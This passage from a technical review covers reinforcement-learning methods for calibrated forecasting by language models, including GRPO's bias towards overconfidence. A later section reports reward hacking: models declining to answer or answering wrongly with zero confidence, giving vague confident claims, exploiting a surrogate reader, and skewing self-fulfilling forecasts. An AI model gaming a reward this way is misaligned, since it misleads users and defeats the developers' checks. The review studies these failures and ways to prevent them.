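Levy chose prices after an experiment on how noise affects learning, which used school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward depended on how far the model's answer was from the correct one. In another, Levy treated the correct answer as a percentage chance and randomly replaced it with 100 or 0, so an answer of 60 had a 60% chance of becoming 100.

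After 512 problems, the model gave the original answer about 75% of the time when trained on the real answers and about 65% of the time when trained on the random ones. A model rewarded only for correct formatting reached about 67.5%, so training on random answers seems to have been worse than training without any answers.

This result probably overstates the case for market prices. The noise-free targets were exactly right, whereas prices contain errors, and 512 examples are few for learning from outcomes. Levy also used GRPO's usual division by the spread of rewards, which weakens the thesis's outcome-based results, according to a note added to it in October 2026. Turtel and colleagues improved a model's forecasts using only the outcomes of 10,000 questions.

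### Past win rates in American football

When similar situations occur often, their past results can provide the target. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model to estimate the probability that the team with the ball would win, at any point in an NFL game. They first scored the forecasts against the game's result using the Brier score, which made calibration worse because training pulled the forecasts towards whichever result had occurred.

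They then rewarded the model for matching the past win rate in similar game states. For example, if 70 of 100 teams in a similar position won, the target would be 70%. If those 100 results come from separate games, the target has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with 46 for a single result.

If the past win rate in similar positions is calculated without considering how good the teams are, a strong team and a weak one will get the same target. A narrower definition of similar positions reduces this bias but leaves fewer games to average, so the noise increases. Researchers can't check the target against the true probability because, as *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (2024) notes, nobody can observe a win probability directly.

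With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model matched the calibration of the betting market and was better calibrated than a leading general-purpose model that had no training on the task. The market is a demanding standard, since *How often does the best team win* (2017) reports that researchers in many sports have struggled to estimate win probabilities more accurately than betting markets do.

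But the trained model only matched the Brier score of the general-purpose model and of a simple estimator based on a table of past results. The betting market scored slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information that the others lacked. The trained model seems to have learned roughly what the table already contained, as we would expect when the reward is highest for reproducing past win rates. The method is also hard to apply to one-off events, which have few close precedents.

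### Keeping the reward away from the reasoning

Singh and colleagues also found that when the model reasoned in writing before giving its forecast, training made the reasoning incoherent. When the reward depends only on the final number, training also reinforces bad arguments that happen to precede good numbers.

One solution was to have the model give a probability directly, without any written reasoning, and this version matched the market's calibration. The other was a gradient mask, which lets the model reason but computes the training update only from the tokens that state the forecast. The same parameters produce both the reasoning and the forecast, so the reasoning could still change indirectly, but the reward no longer reinforces particular arguments.

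With the mask, the model's forecast still followed from its reasoning, which matters if people want to check why the model gave a probability. Bani-Harouni and colleagues used a similar restriction when they trained only the stated confidence.

### Forecasts from a crowd

In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to correct other models' forecasts. They trained it on 7,824 questions, using both the outcomes and the spread of human forecasts. The spread came from individual forecasters on Metaculus and from prices at different times on Polymarket.

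When the model corrected forecasts by Claude Sonnet 4, its Brier score was 0.125 after training on human forecasts alone, 0.127 after training on outcomes alone and 0.126 after training on both. Claude's original forecasts scored 0.146. The differences between the three kinds of training are too small to matter, so the human forecasts were about as useful as outcomes.

The average human forecast scored 0.061, far better than any version of the model. The model had only the question and Claude's forecast, while the human forecasters could follow the news. The Polymarket average also included prices from later in each market's life, when more was known.

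Dai and colleagues then altered the human forecasts in the training data to see which errors the model would learn. They kept the real outcomes in training, with equal weight. The table shows the results with Claude's forecasts.

| Change to the human forecasts | Brier score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.126 | 0.744 | 0.036 |
| Half replaced with random numbers | 0.144 | 0.728 | 0.138 |
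| Moved halfway towards 50% | 0.157 | 0.733 | 0.174 |
| Moved away from 50% by half as much again | 0.125 | 0.745 | 0.032 |
| Raised by 10 percentage points | 0.137 | 0.739 | 0.109 |
| Lowered by 10 percentage points | 0.125 | 0.740 | 0.030 |

The model still ranked events about equally well after every change, but its calibration got much worse in three cases. Random numbers made it worse because they average 50%, so they pull forecasts towards 50% instead of cancelling out. Including the real outcomes wasn't enough to correct these errors.

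Lowering or exaggerating the human forecasts did no harm. Dai and colleagues point out that 83% of the test events didn't happen, so changes that push most forecasts towards zero can look harmless or even helpful. The same changes might have done harm on a test set where more of the events happened.

### Stronger models, ensembles and logical consistency

Crowds and markets cover a limited set of questions, but a strong language model can give a forecast for almost any question. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, combined such forecasts with outcomes and the rules of probability. Their procedure was:

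1. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote about six related questions for each original one. They included its opposite, sets of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and chains in which each event implies the next.
2. GPT-5.1 searched the web, forecast every question and explained its reasoning.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, read the forecasts and explanations for the whole group and gave a revised probability for each question.

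The smaller model was finetuned to minimise the sum of the Brier score on the original questions, the squared distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts, and a penalty for inconsistency. For an event and its opposite, the inconsistency penalty is (p + p′ − 1)², where p and p′ are the two forecasts. If the model gives them 60% and 50%, the penalty is 0.1² = 0.01.

Consistency alone can't replace outcomes, because a model that gives 50% to every event and its opposite is consistent. An inconsistency also doesn't show which forecast to change. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction, but if the true chances are 40% and 30%, it also makes the correct 40% forecast wrong.

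The model is penalised for departing from GPT-5.1's forecasts, so it learns some of GPT-5.1's errors. The three penalties have nearly equal weights, but the Brier score is averaged over only the original questions, while the distance from GPT-5.1 is averaged over about seven times as many. For an original question, the outcome therefore has about seven times as much influence as GPT-5.1's forecast. If the true chance is 70% and GPT-5.1 consistently says 60%, these two penalties together favour a forecast of about 69%. The generated questions have no Brier penalty, so GPT-5.1's errors affect those forecasts more.

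Yuan and colleagues tested the method on 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026. It improved GPT-5.1's Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. The table compares the method with other versions of it and with simpler methods. Inconsistency here means that probabilities that should add up to 1 do not.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
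| Without the inconsistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% |
| Without GPT-5.1's explanations | −2.7% | −82% |
| Ten forecasts of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts, no training | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest change that makes forecasts consistent, no training | −2.8% | −100% |

The inconsistency penalty made forecasts more consistent but apparently no more accurate. Removing the penalty also doubled the weight on outcomes, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the penalty's effect. Most of the improvement in accuracy depended on access to GPT-5.1's explanations, which let the smaller model weigh the evidence behind conflicting forecasts.

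An ensemble's average could also serve as a training target, since it removes some of the random variation between forecasts. The version with ten forecasts of the same question comes close to this, because it penalised differences between the ten revised forecasts and so pushed them towards a common value. But it still needed ten GPT-5.1 forecasts for each new question, so it didn't reduce computation as distillation normally does. An average also keeps any error that all the forecasts share.

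Consistency is still useful when people ask about the same event in different ways. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions but 0.176 on their opposites. After training, the scores were 0.138 and 0.141, so the wording of a question made much less difference.

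## Can the learning algorithm spoil a sound reward?

With a proper scoring rule, forecasting the true probability earns the best average reward. But the model will only learn to forecast it if its updates follow the average reward, and the usual version of GRPO's updates don't when outcomes are random. GRPO can then push forecasts towards 0 or 1 even when the reward is a Brier or log score.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

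For a group of G responses to the same prompt, GRPO gives response i, which earned reward rᵢ, an advantage of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update pushes each response's probability up or down according to its advantage.

Subtracting the group's mean reward does no harm. Because the mean includes the response's own reward, the average update is multiplied by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. In a group of four, this shrinks the update by a quarter. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that adjusting the learning rate can compensate for this constant factor.

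The division is also fairly harmless when the right answer is fixed, as in maths. It multiplies all the advantages for a question by the same number, which changes how much the model learns from that question but not which responses it favours.

The outcome of an event is random, and every forecast in the group is scored against the same outcome. In the earlier example, an event is 70% likely and a model samples two forecasts, 70% and 90%. The table shows the advantage of the 90% forecast.

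| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtracted only | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Also divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

The Brier score discourages overconfidence because the 90% forecast loses four times as much from a miss as it gains from a hit. The division makes the gain and the loss equal, so the 90% forecast gains on average just because the event usually happens.

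### Where the forecasts end up

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, analysed this bias for yes-or-no events. If an event has probability p, the average reward should weight the case where it happens by p and the case where it doesn't by 1 − p. GRPO in effect divides each weight by the standard deviation of the group's rewards in that case, and the two standard deviations differ.

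Suppose the model's forecasts cluster around m with a small spread s. Near m, the Brier reward changes at a rate of 2(1 − m) if the event happens and 2m if it doesn't, so the two standard deviations are about 2(1 − m)s and 2ms. After the division, the weights are proportional to p/(1 − m) and (1 − p)/m. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weight on the event happening is

pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − m)).

The updates push the forecasts towards this number as if it were the true probability. If the true chance is 0.7 and the forecasts cluster there, the target is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84. When the forecasts reach 0.84, the target rises to about 0.93, then 0.97, and so on towards 1. Each step multiplies the odds by 7/3, the event's true odds, as if the model were counting the same evidence again.

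If the true chance is below one half, the forecasts move towards 0 in the same way. If it is exactly one half, the target is wherever the forecasts already are, so nothing pulls them back to 50%.

The log score leads to the same target because its standard deviations, about s/m and s/(1 − m), have the same ratio as the Brier score's. Bereket and Leskovec suspected that other strictly proper scores would behave similarly, and any smooth one must when the spread is small. If the true probability is m, the best forecast must be m, so the slopes of the reward in the two cases must cancel when weighted by m and 1 − m. The sizes of the slopes, and therefore the standard deviations, are in the ratio (1 − m) to m.

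For a tight cluster, then, dividing has about the same effect as replacing the proper score with the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Training with that penalty leads a forecaster to round to 0 or 1.

The bias grows as the model's forecasts become more consistent. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulations of an event with a 70% chance, GRPO's advantages were nearly correct when the model was equally likely to give any forecast from 1% to 99%, but they favoured overconfidence when the forecasts clustered around 70%. The clustered forecasts had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, which gives a target of about 0.8 with either score.

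The same problem can arise when a model states confidence in its own answer. If every response in a group gives the same answer, they all share one outcome, right or wrong, just as forecasts of one event do.

### Training with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec compared four algorithms, all with the log score as the reward. One was REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward and doesn't divide the result by the group's standard deviation.

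Their first test used synthetic data. Each of 10,000 questions belonged to one of 20 categories, and each category had its own hidden rate of "yes" answers. The model was a simple table rather than a language model, and it learned which of 99 probabilities to give for each category. In the second test, they trained Qwen3-4B on the results of laboratory experiments. The model had to predict whether reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in the cell. They balanced the data so that half the answers were "yes".

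| Algorithm | ECE, synthetic | AUROC, synthetic | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

On the synthetic data, the model trained with ordinary GRPO forecast 1% for every category with a true rate below 50% and 99% for every category above it. The true rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so those above 50% averaged about 75%. A forecast of 99% is therefore about 24 points too high on average for these categories, which matches the ECE in the table.

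Accuracy was about the same for all four algorithms because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. AUROC fell because events with a 60% chance and events with a 95% chance got the same forecast.

The gene experiment shows where GRPO ends up rather than the best model it could produce. The researchers used the version with the best validation score for each of the other three algorithms. They used the GRPO version from the same training step, although its validation reward had started to fall much earlier. Stopping GRPO early would probably have limited the damage.

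They also tested clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on how much each update can change the model. Clipping can bias the updates too, but even very tight limits barely changed calibration on the synthetic data.

The bias also appears in forecasts of real events. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, their model's forecasts became much less extreme. On their larger training set, GRPO without the division (Brier score 0.192, ECE 0.054) did about as well as ReMax (0.190 and 0.062), which doesn't divide either.

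### When there are several possible outcomes

*AlphaBet* extends the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes. Let qₖ be the probability of outcome k given the evidence the model has found. Let σₖ be the standard deviation of the rewards that the model's forecasts would earn if k happened. For a large group, the updates aim for probabilities proportional to

qₖ / σₖ.

In practice, the algorithm adds a tiny constant to σₖ to avoid dividing by zero. The target is correct only if σₖ is the same for every outcome. If more likely outcomes have smaller values of σₖ, the target is too sharp. If σₖ varies in some other way, the division can flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another.

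As an example of how flattening can happen, suppose A has a 40% chance, B 35% and C 25%. The model always gives B 35% but varies how it splits the other 65% between A and C. If B happens, the Brier penalty is slightly lower the more evenly the model split that 65%. This effect is normally weak, but the division makes it as strong as the effects of A or C happening. While A has the larger share, its probability is pushed down whenever B or C happens, which is 60% of the time. The forecasts drift towards about 32.5% each for A and C.

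With the log score, training from the same starting point moves the forecast in the opposite direction. The log score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened, so when B happens, every forecast in the group gets the same reward and the model learns nothing. A happens more often than C, so A's probability keeps rising at C's expense.

AlphaBet tested the effect by training GLM-4.5-Air with each score, with and without the division. The table shows the results on Forecast-Dojo after 39 training steps.

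| Reward | Division | Brier score | Log score | Unusable forecasts, out of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.01 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.52 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.13 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.54 | 13 |

The division made both scores worse, whichever one was used as the reward. With the division, the model trained on the log score did worse than both the untrained model (0.731) and a forecast that gives every outcome the same probability (0.771).

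Unusable forecasts account for part of the difference between the two Brier-trained models. They got the worst possible Brier score, 2, and the model trained with the division produced many more of them. Excluding them shrinks the gap from 0.09 to about 0.04. Excluding them from the log-trained pair makes almost no difference to the gap.

When the researchers compared only the forecasts that were usable in both versions, the differences in Brier and log scores were still statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy weren't (p = 0.10 and 0.11). These tests account for variation between questions but not between training runs. Most of the damage was to calibration rather than to the model's ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones. The theory allows for flattening, but these forecasts became too sharp.

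The theory also assumes that all the forecasts in a group use the same evidence, but AlphaBet's agents run their own searches and may find different articles.

### Why developers keep the division

Dividing by the standard deviation keeps updates similar in size across questions, which can make training faster or more stable. In *Learning to Correct* (2026), the division helped three related methods learn a maze task from fewer samples.

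*GDPO* (2026) reports a more serious failure without the division. The paper trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. With ordinary GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used the right format 76% of the time. Without the division, it averaged 0% over five runs, although its accuracy was about the same (29% against 30%).

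The evidence from forecasting is mixed. Turtel and colleagues saw garbled text after removing the division, but AlphaBet's Brier-trained model produced far fewer unusable forecasts without the division.

The division distorts probabilities in forecasting, but not in the maze or tool-calling tasks, because their outcomes aren't random. Forecasting developers can deal with bad formatting without it, for example by using Turtel and colleagues' guardrails. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also leaves out the division when it trains with a Brier reward, because dividing can magnify tiny differences between rewards.

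### When only the chosen option's outcome is known

Sometimes a model learns only whether its choice was right. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a legal office that sends each court communication to one of its units. If the choice was wrong, the office doesn't learn which unit would have been right. The models in the paper give a probability for every option at once, without writing any text.

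Suppose the model gives option a the probability pₐ and samples an option from these probabilities. Let cₐ be 1 if option a is right and 0 if wrong. REINFORCE, a simple forerunner of PPO and GRPO, multiplies the reward by ∇log pₐ, the direction of parameter change that most increases the log probability of the chosen option.

If the reward is just cₐ, the model learns to be certain. *LightDecision-1* (2026) illustrates this with two options that are right 70% and 30% of the time. Always picking the first earns 0.7 on average, while picking each as often as it is right earns only 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

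Subtracting the option's own probability fixes this. With a reward of cₐ − pₐ, the average update is

Σ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ)∇log pₐ = Σ (cₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ

= −½ ∇ Σ (pₐ − cₐ)².

The first step uses pₐ∇log pₐ = ∇pₐ, and the second is the chain rule. The sum in the last line is the Brier score over all the options, so the average update is half the gradient that improves the Brier score, and the factor of one half only affects the step size. In the 70/30 example, the average reward for picking the first option is 0.7 − p, where p is the probability the model gives it. This average is positive when p is below 70% and negative when p is above 70%.

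Antunes and colleagues recommend this reward only when the model can't see the full answer. If it can, the developer can compute the Brier score for all the options and improve it directly, which leads to the same optimum without sampling noise.

*LightDecision-1* removes part of that noise. The part of the Brier gradient that comes from subtracting pₐ doesn't depend on the outcome, so the method calculates it exactly. It estimates the rest by sampling 16 options and checking them all against one outcome. Like RLOO, it uses the average of the other samples as the baseline and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its updates are correct on average.

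A similar-looking reward fails badly. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, rewarded each sampled option with the Brier score of its own probability, 1 − (cₐ − pₐ)², where pₐ is the model's probability for the option and cₐ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model gives the right option 60% and a wrong one 5%. Picking the right option scores 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and picking the wrong one scores 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975. The higher score is correct for the 5% forecast, but REINFORCE uses it to make the wrong option more likely. In one of Yuan's runs, accuracy on questions with an ordered scale of answers fell from 64% to 11%. This doesn't happen when the model writes its confidence as a separate number, because the update then makes that number more likely, not the wrong option.

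The same score works if the developer treats (cₐ − pₐ)² as a loss and adjusts pₐ directly to reduce it. Yuan tested this on Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank, using 5,000 past choices, each marked right or wrong. The resulting model was 2.6 points more accurate than one finetuned on only the right choices, and its ECE was 0.053 lower. Training on the right answer to every question gave only 1.5 points more accuracy.

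## How can a model game a reward for calibration?

Even without the distortion that GRPO introduces by dividing by the spread of rewards, training can teach a model behaviour that the reward favours but its designers didn't want. With the Brier score, an honest forecast of an event with probability p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. A model that can choose what it forecasts can therefore improve its score without learning anything, by choosing things that are certain. It might give an answer that is sure to be wrong and assign it a probability of 0%, or make a claim too vague to be false and assign it 100%. If its forecasts influence events, it might even make them more predictable.

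### Deliberate wrong answers

Tan and colleagues use the term confidence reward hacking for answering wrongly, or not at all, with low confidence because this pays more than an honest attempt. RLCR prevents it by giving a point for a right answer, but one point is enough only if the confidence penalty isn't too large. Suppose the reward is

R = c − k(q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the stated confidence and k is the weight of the penalty. RLCR uses k = 1. If a model has probability p of being right and honestly states q = p, its expected reward is

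p − kp(1 − p).

A model that gives a deliberately wrong answer and states 0% confidence gets a reward of exactly 0. An honest attempt has a higher expected reward only if the model's chance of being right, p, is above 1 − 1/k, where k is the weight on the squared penalty. This threshold is 0 when k = 1, so an honest attempt is always better, but it rises to 50% when k = 2. With k = 2 and a 40% chance of being right, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.08, so the model does better by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. With a log penalty of weight 1 instead of the squared penalty, the threshold is about 65%.

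There is a simple test for any reward of this kind. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. The expected reward for honesty is

V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p).

If the reward is proper, stating p is the best choice, so p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0. That leaves

V′(p) = f(p) − g(p).

A better chance of being right therefore raises the expected reward only if, at the same confidence, right answers get a higher reward than wrong ones. As confidence falls, the reward for a right answer, f, falls and the reward for a wrong answer, g, rises, so the gap between them is smallest at zero confidence. Tan and colleagues prove that a reward never favours deliberate errors if it is proper and if, at almost zero confidence, a right answer gets at least as high a reward as a wrong one, and they also prove the converse.

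| Reward | Right answer, confidence near 0 | Wrong answer, confidence near 0 | When does a deliberate error pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 1 | 0 | Never |
| RLCR (k = 1) | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Brier penalty doubled (k = 2) | −1 | 0 | Below a 50% chance |
| Log penalty, weight 1 | −∞ | 0 | Below about 65% |
| Brier penalty alone | −1 | 0 | Whenever the answer isn't certain |

RLCR only just passes. The log penalty can also pass if the developer limits how low the stated confidence, q, can go. With a penalty weight of 1, the limit would have to be 27%, which would make the model useless on hard questions. Tan and colleagues used a weight of about 0.19, for which a limit of 0.5% is enough. Alternatively, the developer can apply the unlimited penalty only to wrong answers. Tan and colleagues' "Brier-log hybrid" gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong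 one, so a right answer never gets less than zero.

### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each reward on two sets of maths problems (BigMath and DeepMath) and on HotpotQA. For one version of HotpotQA, they removed two source paragraphs at random, so some questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them. The table gives accuracy after training.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, medium | HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, easy | HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, hard |
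|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 32% | 39% | 63% | 21% |
| RLCR | 31% | 38% | 63% | 20% |
| k = 2 | 32% | 0% | 53% | 10% |
| Log penalty, weight 1 | 27% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Log penalty, weight 0.19 | 31% | 41% | 63% | 21% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 32% | 23% | 61% | 19% |
| Brier or log penalty alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without any reward for being right, the model stopped answering almost completely. On HotpotQA, the two rewards that only partly discourage deliberate errors reduced accuracy proportionally more on hard questions than on easy ones, as the theory predicts. On DeepMath, the model gave up even on the easy problems, where correctness-only training reached 53% accuracy. This may be because the model was less accurate early in training and, once it had given up, produced no right answers to learn from.

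BigMath doesn't fit the theory so well. The model was right on only 32% of the hard problems, yet doubling the penalty had almost no effect. That average could come from a mix of many problems that the model nearly always solves and many that it never solves, and giving up on the second group wouldn't lower accuracy.

By the last step of training with k = 2, the model had become selective about which questions it answered. Tan and colleagues picked three questions, with eight responses to each, to illustrate the range of behaviour. On the first question, all eight responses named the same television company with 60% or 70% confidence. On the second, six responses were similar to "Unknown" with confidence 0, and two gave an answer with 60% or 70% confidence. On the third, none of the eight responses gave an answer.

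Results for other models were less consistent. Qwen3 4B didn't game either reward on DeepMath, but on the hard HotpotQA questions it declined to answer 53% of the time with k = 2 and 66% with the log penalty, compared with 6% after correctness-only training. Gemma 4 E2B declined 67% of the time with k = 2 but only 9% with the log penalty, even though the log penalty rewards declining over answering on more questions. The theory can therefore show when declining earns more reward, but it can't predict whether a model will learn to decline in a particular training run.

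A reward that passes the test can still give a model little incentive to find the right answer. The hybrid lowered accuracy on the medium DeepMath problems from 39% to 23%. Qwen3 4B declined to answer 27% of the hard HotpotQA questions before training and 25% after training with RLCR's reward, so the reward seems to have done little to change this behavior. Chandak and colleagues added an extra point for right answers to overcome the same weak incentive in forecasting.

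### Why the RLCR experiments saw less of it

Damani and colleagues also tested a Brier penalty as the only reward. They started with a model they had trained only for correctness, which answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly, and trained its whole response with the penalty. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy fell to zero while its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0.00.

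They then tested RLCR with a log penalty on an artificial task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with hidden probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The instructions let it answer −1 with confidence 0 if it was very unsure. With the log penalty, it gave that answer almost every time and was never right. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

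The log version answered 59.5% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 62.1% for ordinary RLCR, and Damani and colleagues saw no evidence of hacking. However, their test questions came with all the necessary evidence, while two thirds of the training questions didn't. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the log penalty lowered Qwen3 4B's accuracy on the easy HotpotQA questions by only four points, even though the model gave up on two thirds of the hard ones. The RLCR test could have missed a similar pattern. On the six other tasks, the log version was less than three points behind ordinary RLCR, so it didn't collapse.

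A model can game a calibration reward by giving up on some questions. Developers can miss this if they look only at calibration or overall accuracy, because overall accuracy may keep rising anyway. Accuracy and refusals at each level of difficulty are more informative.

Low confidence isn't always a sign of gaming, though. In three of the runs by Tan and colleagues, average confidence stayed at about 10% for hundreds of steps while accuracy improved. The model's written analyses often expressed high confidence, so it was probably reporting confidence on a scale of 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100. The researchers suggest that training reinforced this mistake because low confidence earned a higher reward, but that can't fully explain it, because one of the three runs used the correctness-only reward, which ignores confidence. The problem mostly disappeared when they repeated the runs.

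### Text that pleases the surrogate reader

When the reward comes from a learned model, the model being trained can also exploit the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the surrogate reader in decision-based reinforcement learning takes "fairly sure" to mean 60%, but people take it to mean 80%. The model being trained could then earn a good reward for text that leaves people overconfident. If the surrogate can recognise right answers, the model could also earn a good reward for a paragraph that presents two candidate answers as equally likely and doesn't help a person choose.

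One of several defences that Band and colleagues used against such problems was a KL penalty, which penalises changing the whole style of a paragraph much more than adding one effective phrase. Suppose the summary-distilled model would use a phrase in one paragraph out of 10,000. With their penalty weight of 0.1, using it every time would add a penalty of about 0.1 × log 10,000 = 0.92 points. If the phrase led the surrogate to raise its probability for the true answer from 25% to 75%, the gain would be 1.10 points, which is more than the penalty.

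It is less clear why adding a constant of 5 to every reward reduced hacking. One possible explanation is that the training program gave a fixed reward of zero to some kind of broken output. Log scores are never above zero, so that output would earn more than almost every normal paragraph, and the model could use it to avoid a penalty, as it could by answering "Unknown". With the constant, a normal paragraph earns more than zero as long as the surrogate gives the true answer a probability of at least 0.7%.

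The last check was to use Claude, a stronger reader than the surrogate, to select the final model. Claude could reject a version whose text had misled only the surrogate. But the surrogate had learned to read by imitating Claude, so the same text could mislead both, and this check would not catch it.

The test with human readers is the best evidence that the model didn't seriously exploit the surrogate, but it covered only the answer to the expected question. Band and colleagues acknowledge that many of the model's confidence statements are percentages or similarly unambiguous, and leave interpreting vaguer wording to future work. A surrogate could make more serious mistakes with vaguer wording. When Shu and colleagues trained explanations on Qwen's decisions instead of people's, the explanations helped people much less.

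### Vague claims

A model can raise its score by making less informative claims, because a proper score grades only the probability the model gives to a claim. Suppose a model is 70% sure that an engineer joined a certain racing team in 1981. If it states this with 70% confidence, its expected log score is −0.61. If it writes only that the engineer worked in motor racing, and is 100% sure of that, it can state 100% confidence and its expected score is 0.

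Grading each sentence separately rewards vague sentences, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues added a reward for informativeness to LoVeC. Band and colleagues' method is partly protected because the question comes from a trivia dataset and the model can't change it. A paragraph that described *Treasure Island* only as a classic adventure story would give the reader no answer and earn a very low reward.

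That protection doesn't extend to the rest of the paragraph. Band and colleagues print ten randomly chosen paragraphs from their final model, and nine end with a confident generality. One ends with the claim that tanagers are certainly colourful songbirds. Another, which answers a question asking for the term for elements with properties of both metals and nonmetals, ends with the claim that such a term certainly exists. These endings may come from the summaries used for distillation, and the reward doesn't discourage them.

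A developer could discourage vagueness by asking several detailed questions about each paragraph, without revealing in advance which ones. The model would then lose reward whenever it left out information it had.

### Stock percentages and base rates

The same ten paragraphs also repeat certain percentages. The one about metalloids and the one about a family of proteins both split the probability into 70%, 20% and 10%, with 70% on the right answer in the first and 10% in the second. In the two biographies, every percentage is either 75% or 50%.

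A proper score hardly penalises rounding. If the true probabilities are spread evenly, rounding to the nearest 10 percentage points adds an average of 0.0008 to the Brier score, and rounding to the nearest 25 percentage points adds about 0.005.

A proper score penalises a model for always forecasting the base rate when it has information that would improve its forecasts, but the penalty is small if that information is weak. For example, suppose two kinds of event are equally common, and one has a 60% chance of happening while the other has a 70% chance. A model that forecasts 65% for both loses an average of only 0.0025 per forecast under the Brier score. A model may therefore stay near the base rate because the noise in individual outcomes makes the small gain from leaving it hard to detect.

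Expected calibration error (ECE) can favour base-rate forecasts, so developers who choose between saved versions of a model by ECE alone could select for such forecasts even if they train with a proper scoring rule.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can affect the event it predicts. If a newspaper's AI predicts a bank run, people may withdraw their money and cause one. Researchers call such forecasts performative. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) examine whether a proper score still encourages honesty when forecasts are performative. They treat a forecast as honest if it matches the event's probability after people have reacted to it, and call such a forecast a fixed point.

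Let q be the probability of the event after a forecast of p. The expected Brier penalty is still

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Without influence, the forecaster can't change the second term. With influence, it can reduce that term by making the event more certain. If the best forecast lies between 0 and 1, setting the derivative to zero gives

p − q = q′ × (p − ½),

where q′ is the rate at which the event's probability rises with the forecast. So when forecasts are self-fulfilling, the best one is too extreme, and the error is the strength of the influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%.

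Suppose the honest forecast is 30%, and each ten-point change in the forecast moves the event's probability two points in the same direction. The forecast with the lowest expected penalty is then about 23%, which makes the true probability about 29%. If each ten-point change moves the probability five points, the forecast with the lowest expected penalty is 0%, which makes the true probability 15%. Its expected penalty is 0.15, compared with 0.21 for the honest forecast.

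Oesterheld and colleagues give a formula for the bank run in which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. Under the Brier score, the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected penalty, 0.09, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer the one that probably saves the bank. The forecast of 60% has a penalty of 0.24 because its outcome is less predictable. The lowest expected penalty, 0.054, comes from dishonestly predicting a run with certainty, which makes a run about 95% likely.

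They prove that no strictly proper score avoids this problem in general. For every such score, there are cases where the only fixed point doesn't score best, even if the influence is weak. If the influence varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations with a score equivalent to Brier's, errors of more than 5–10% were common. For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows a limit on the influence can construct a score that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired. With three or more outcomes, this is impossible.

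*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also shows that proper scores can reward manipulation. It adds audits to its model and constructs a simple class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate.

### Conditional forecasts

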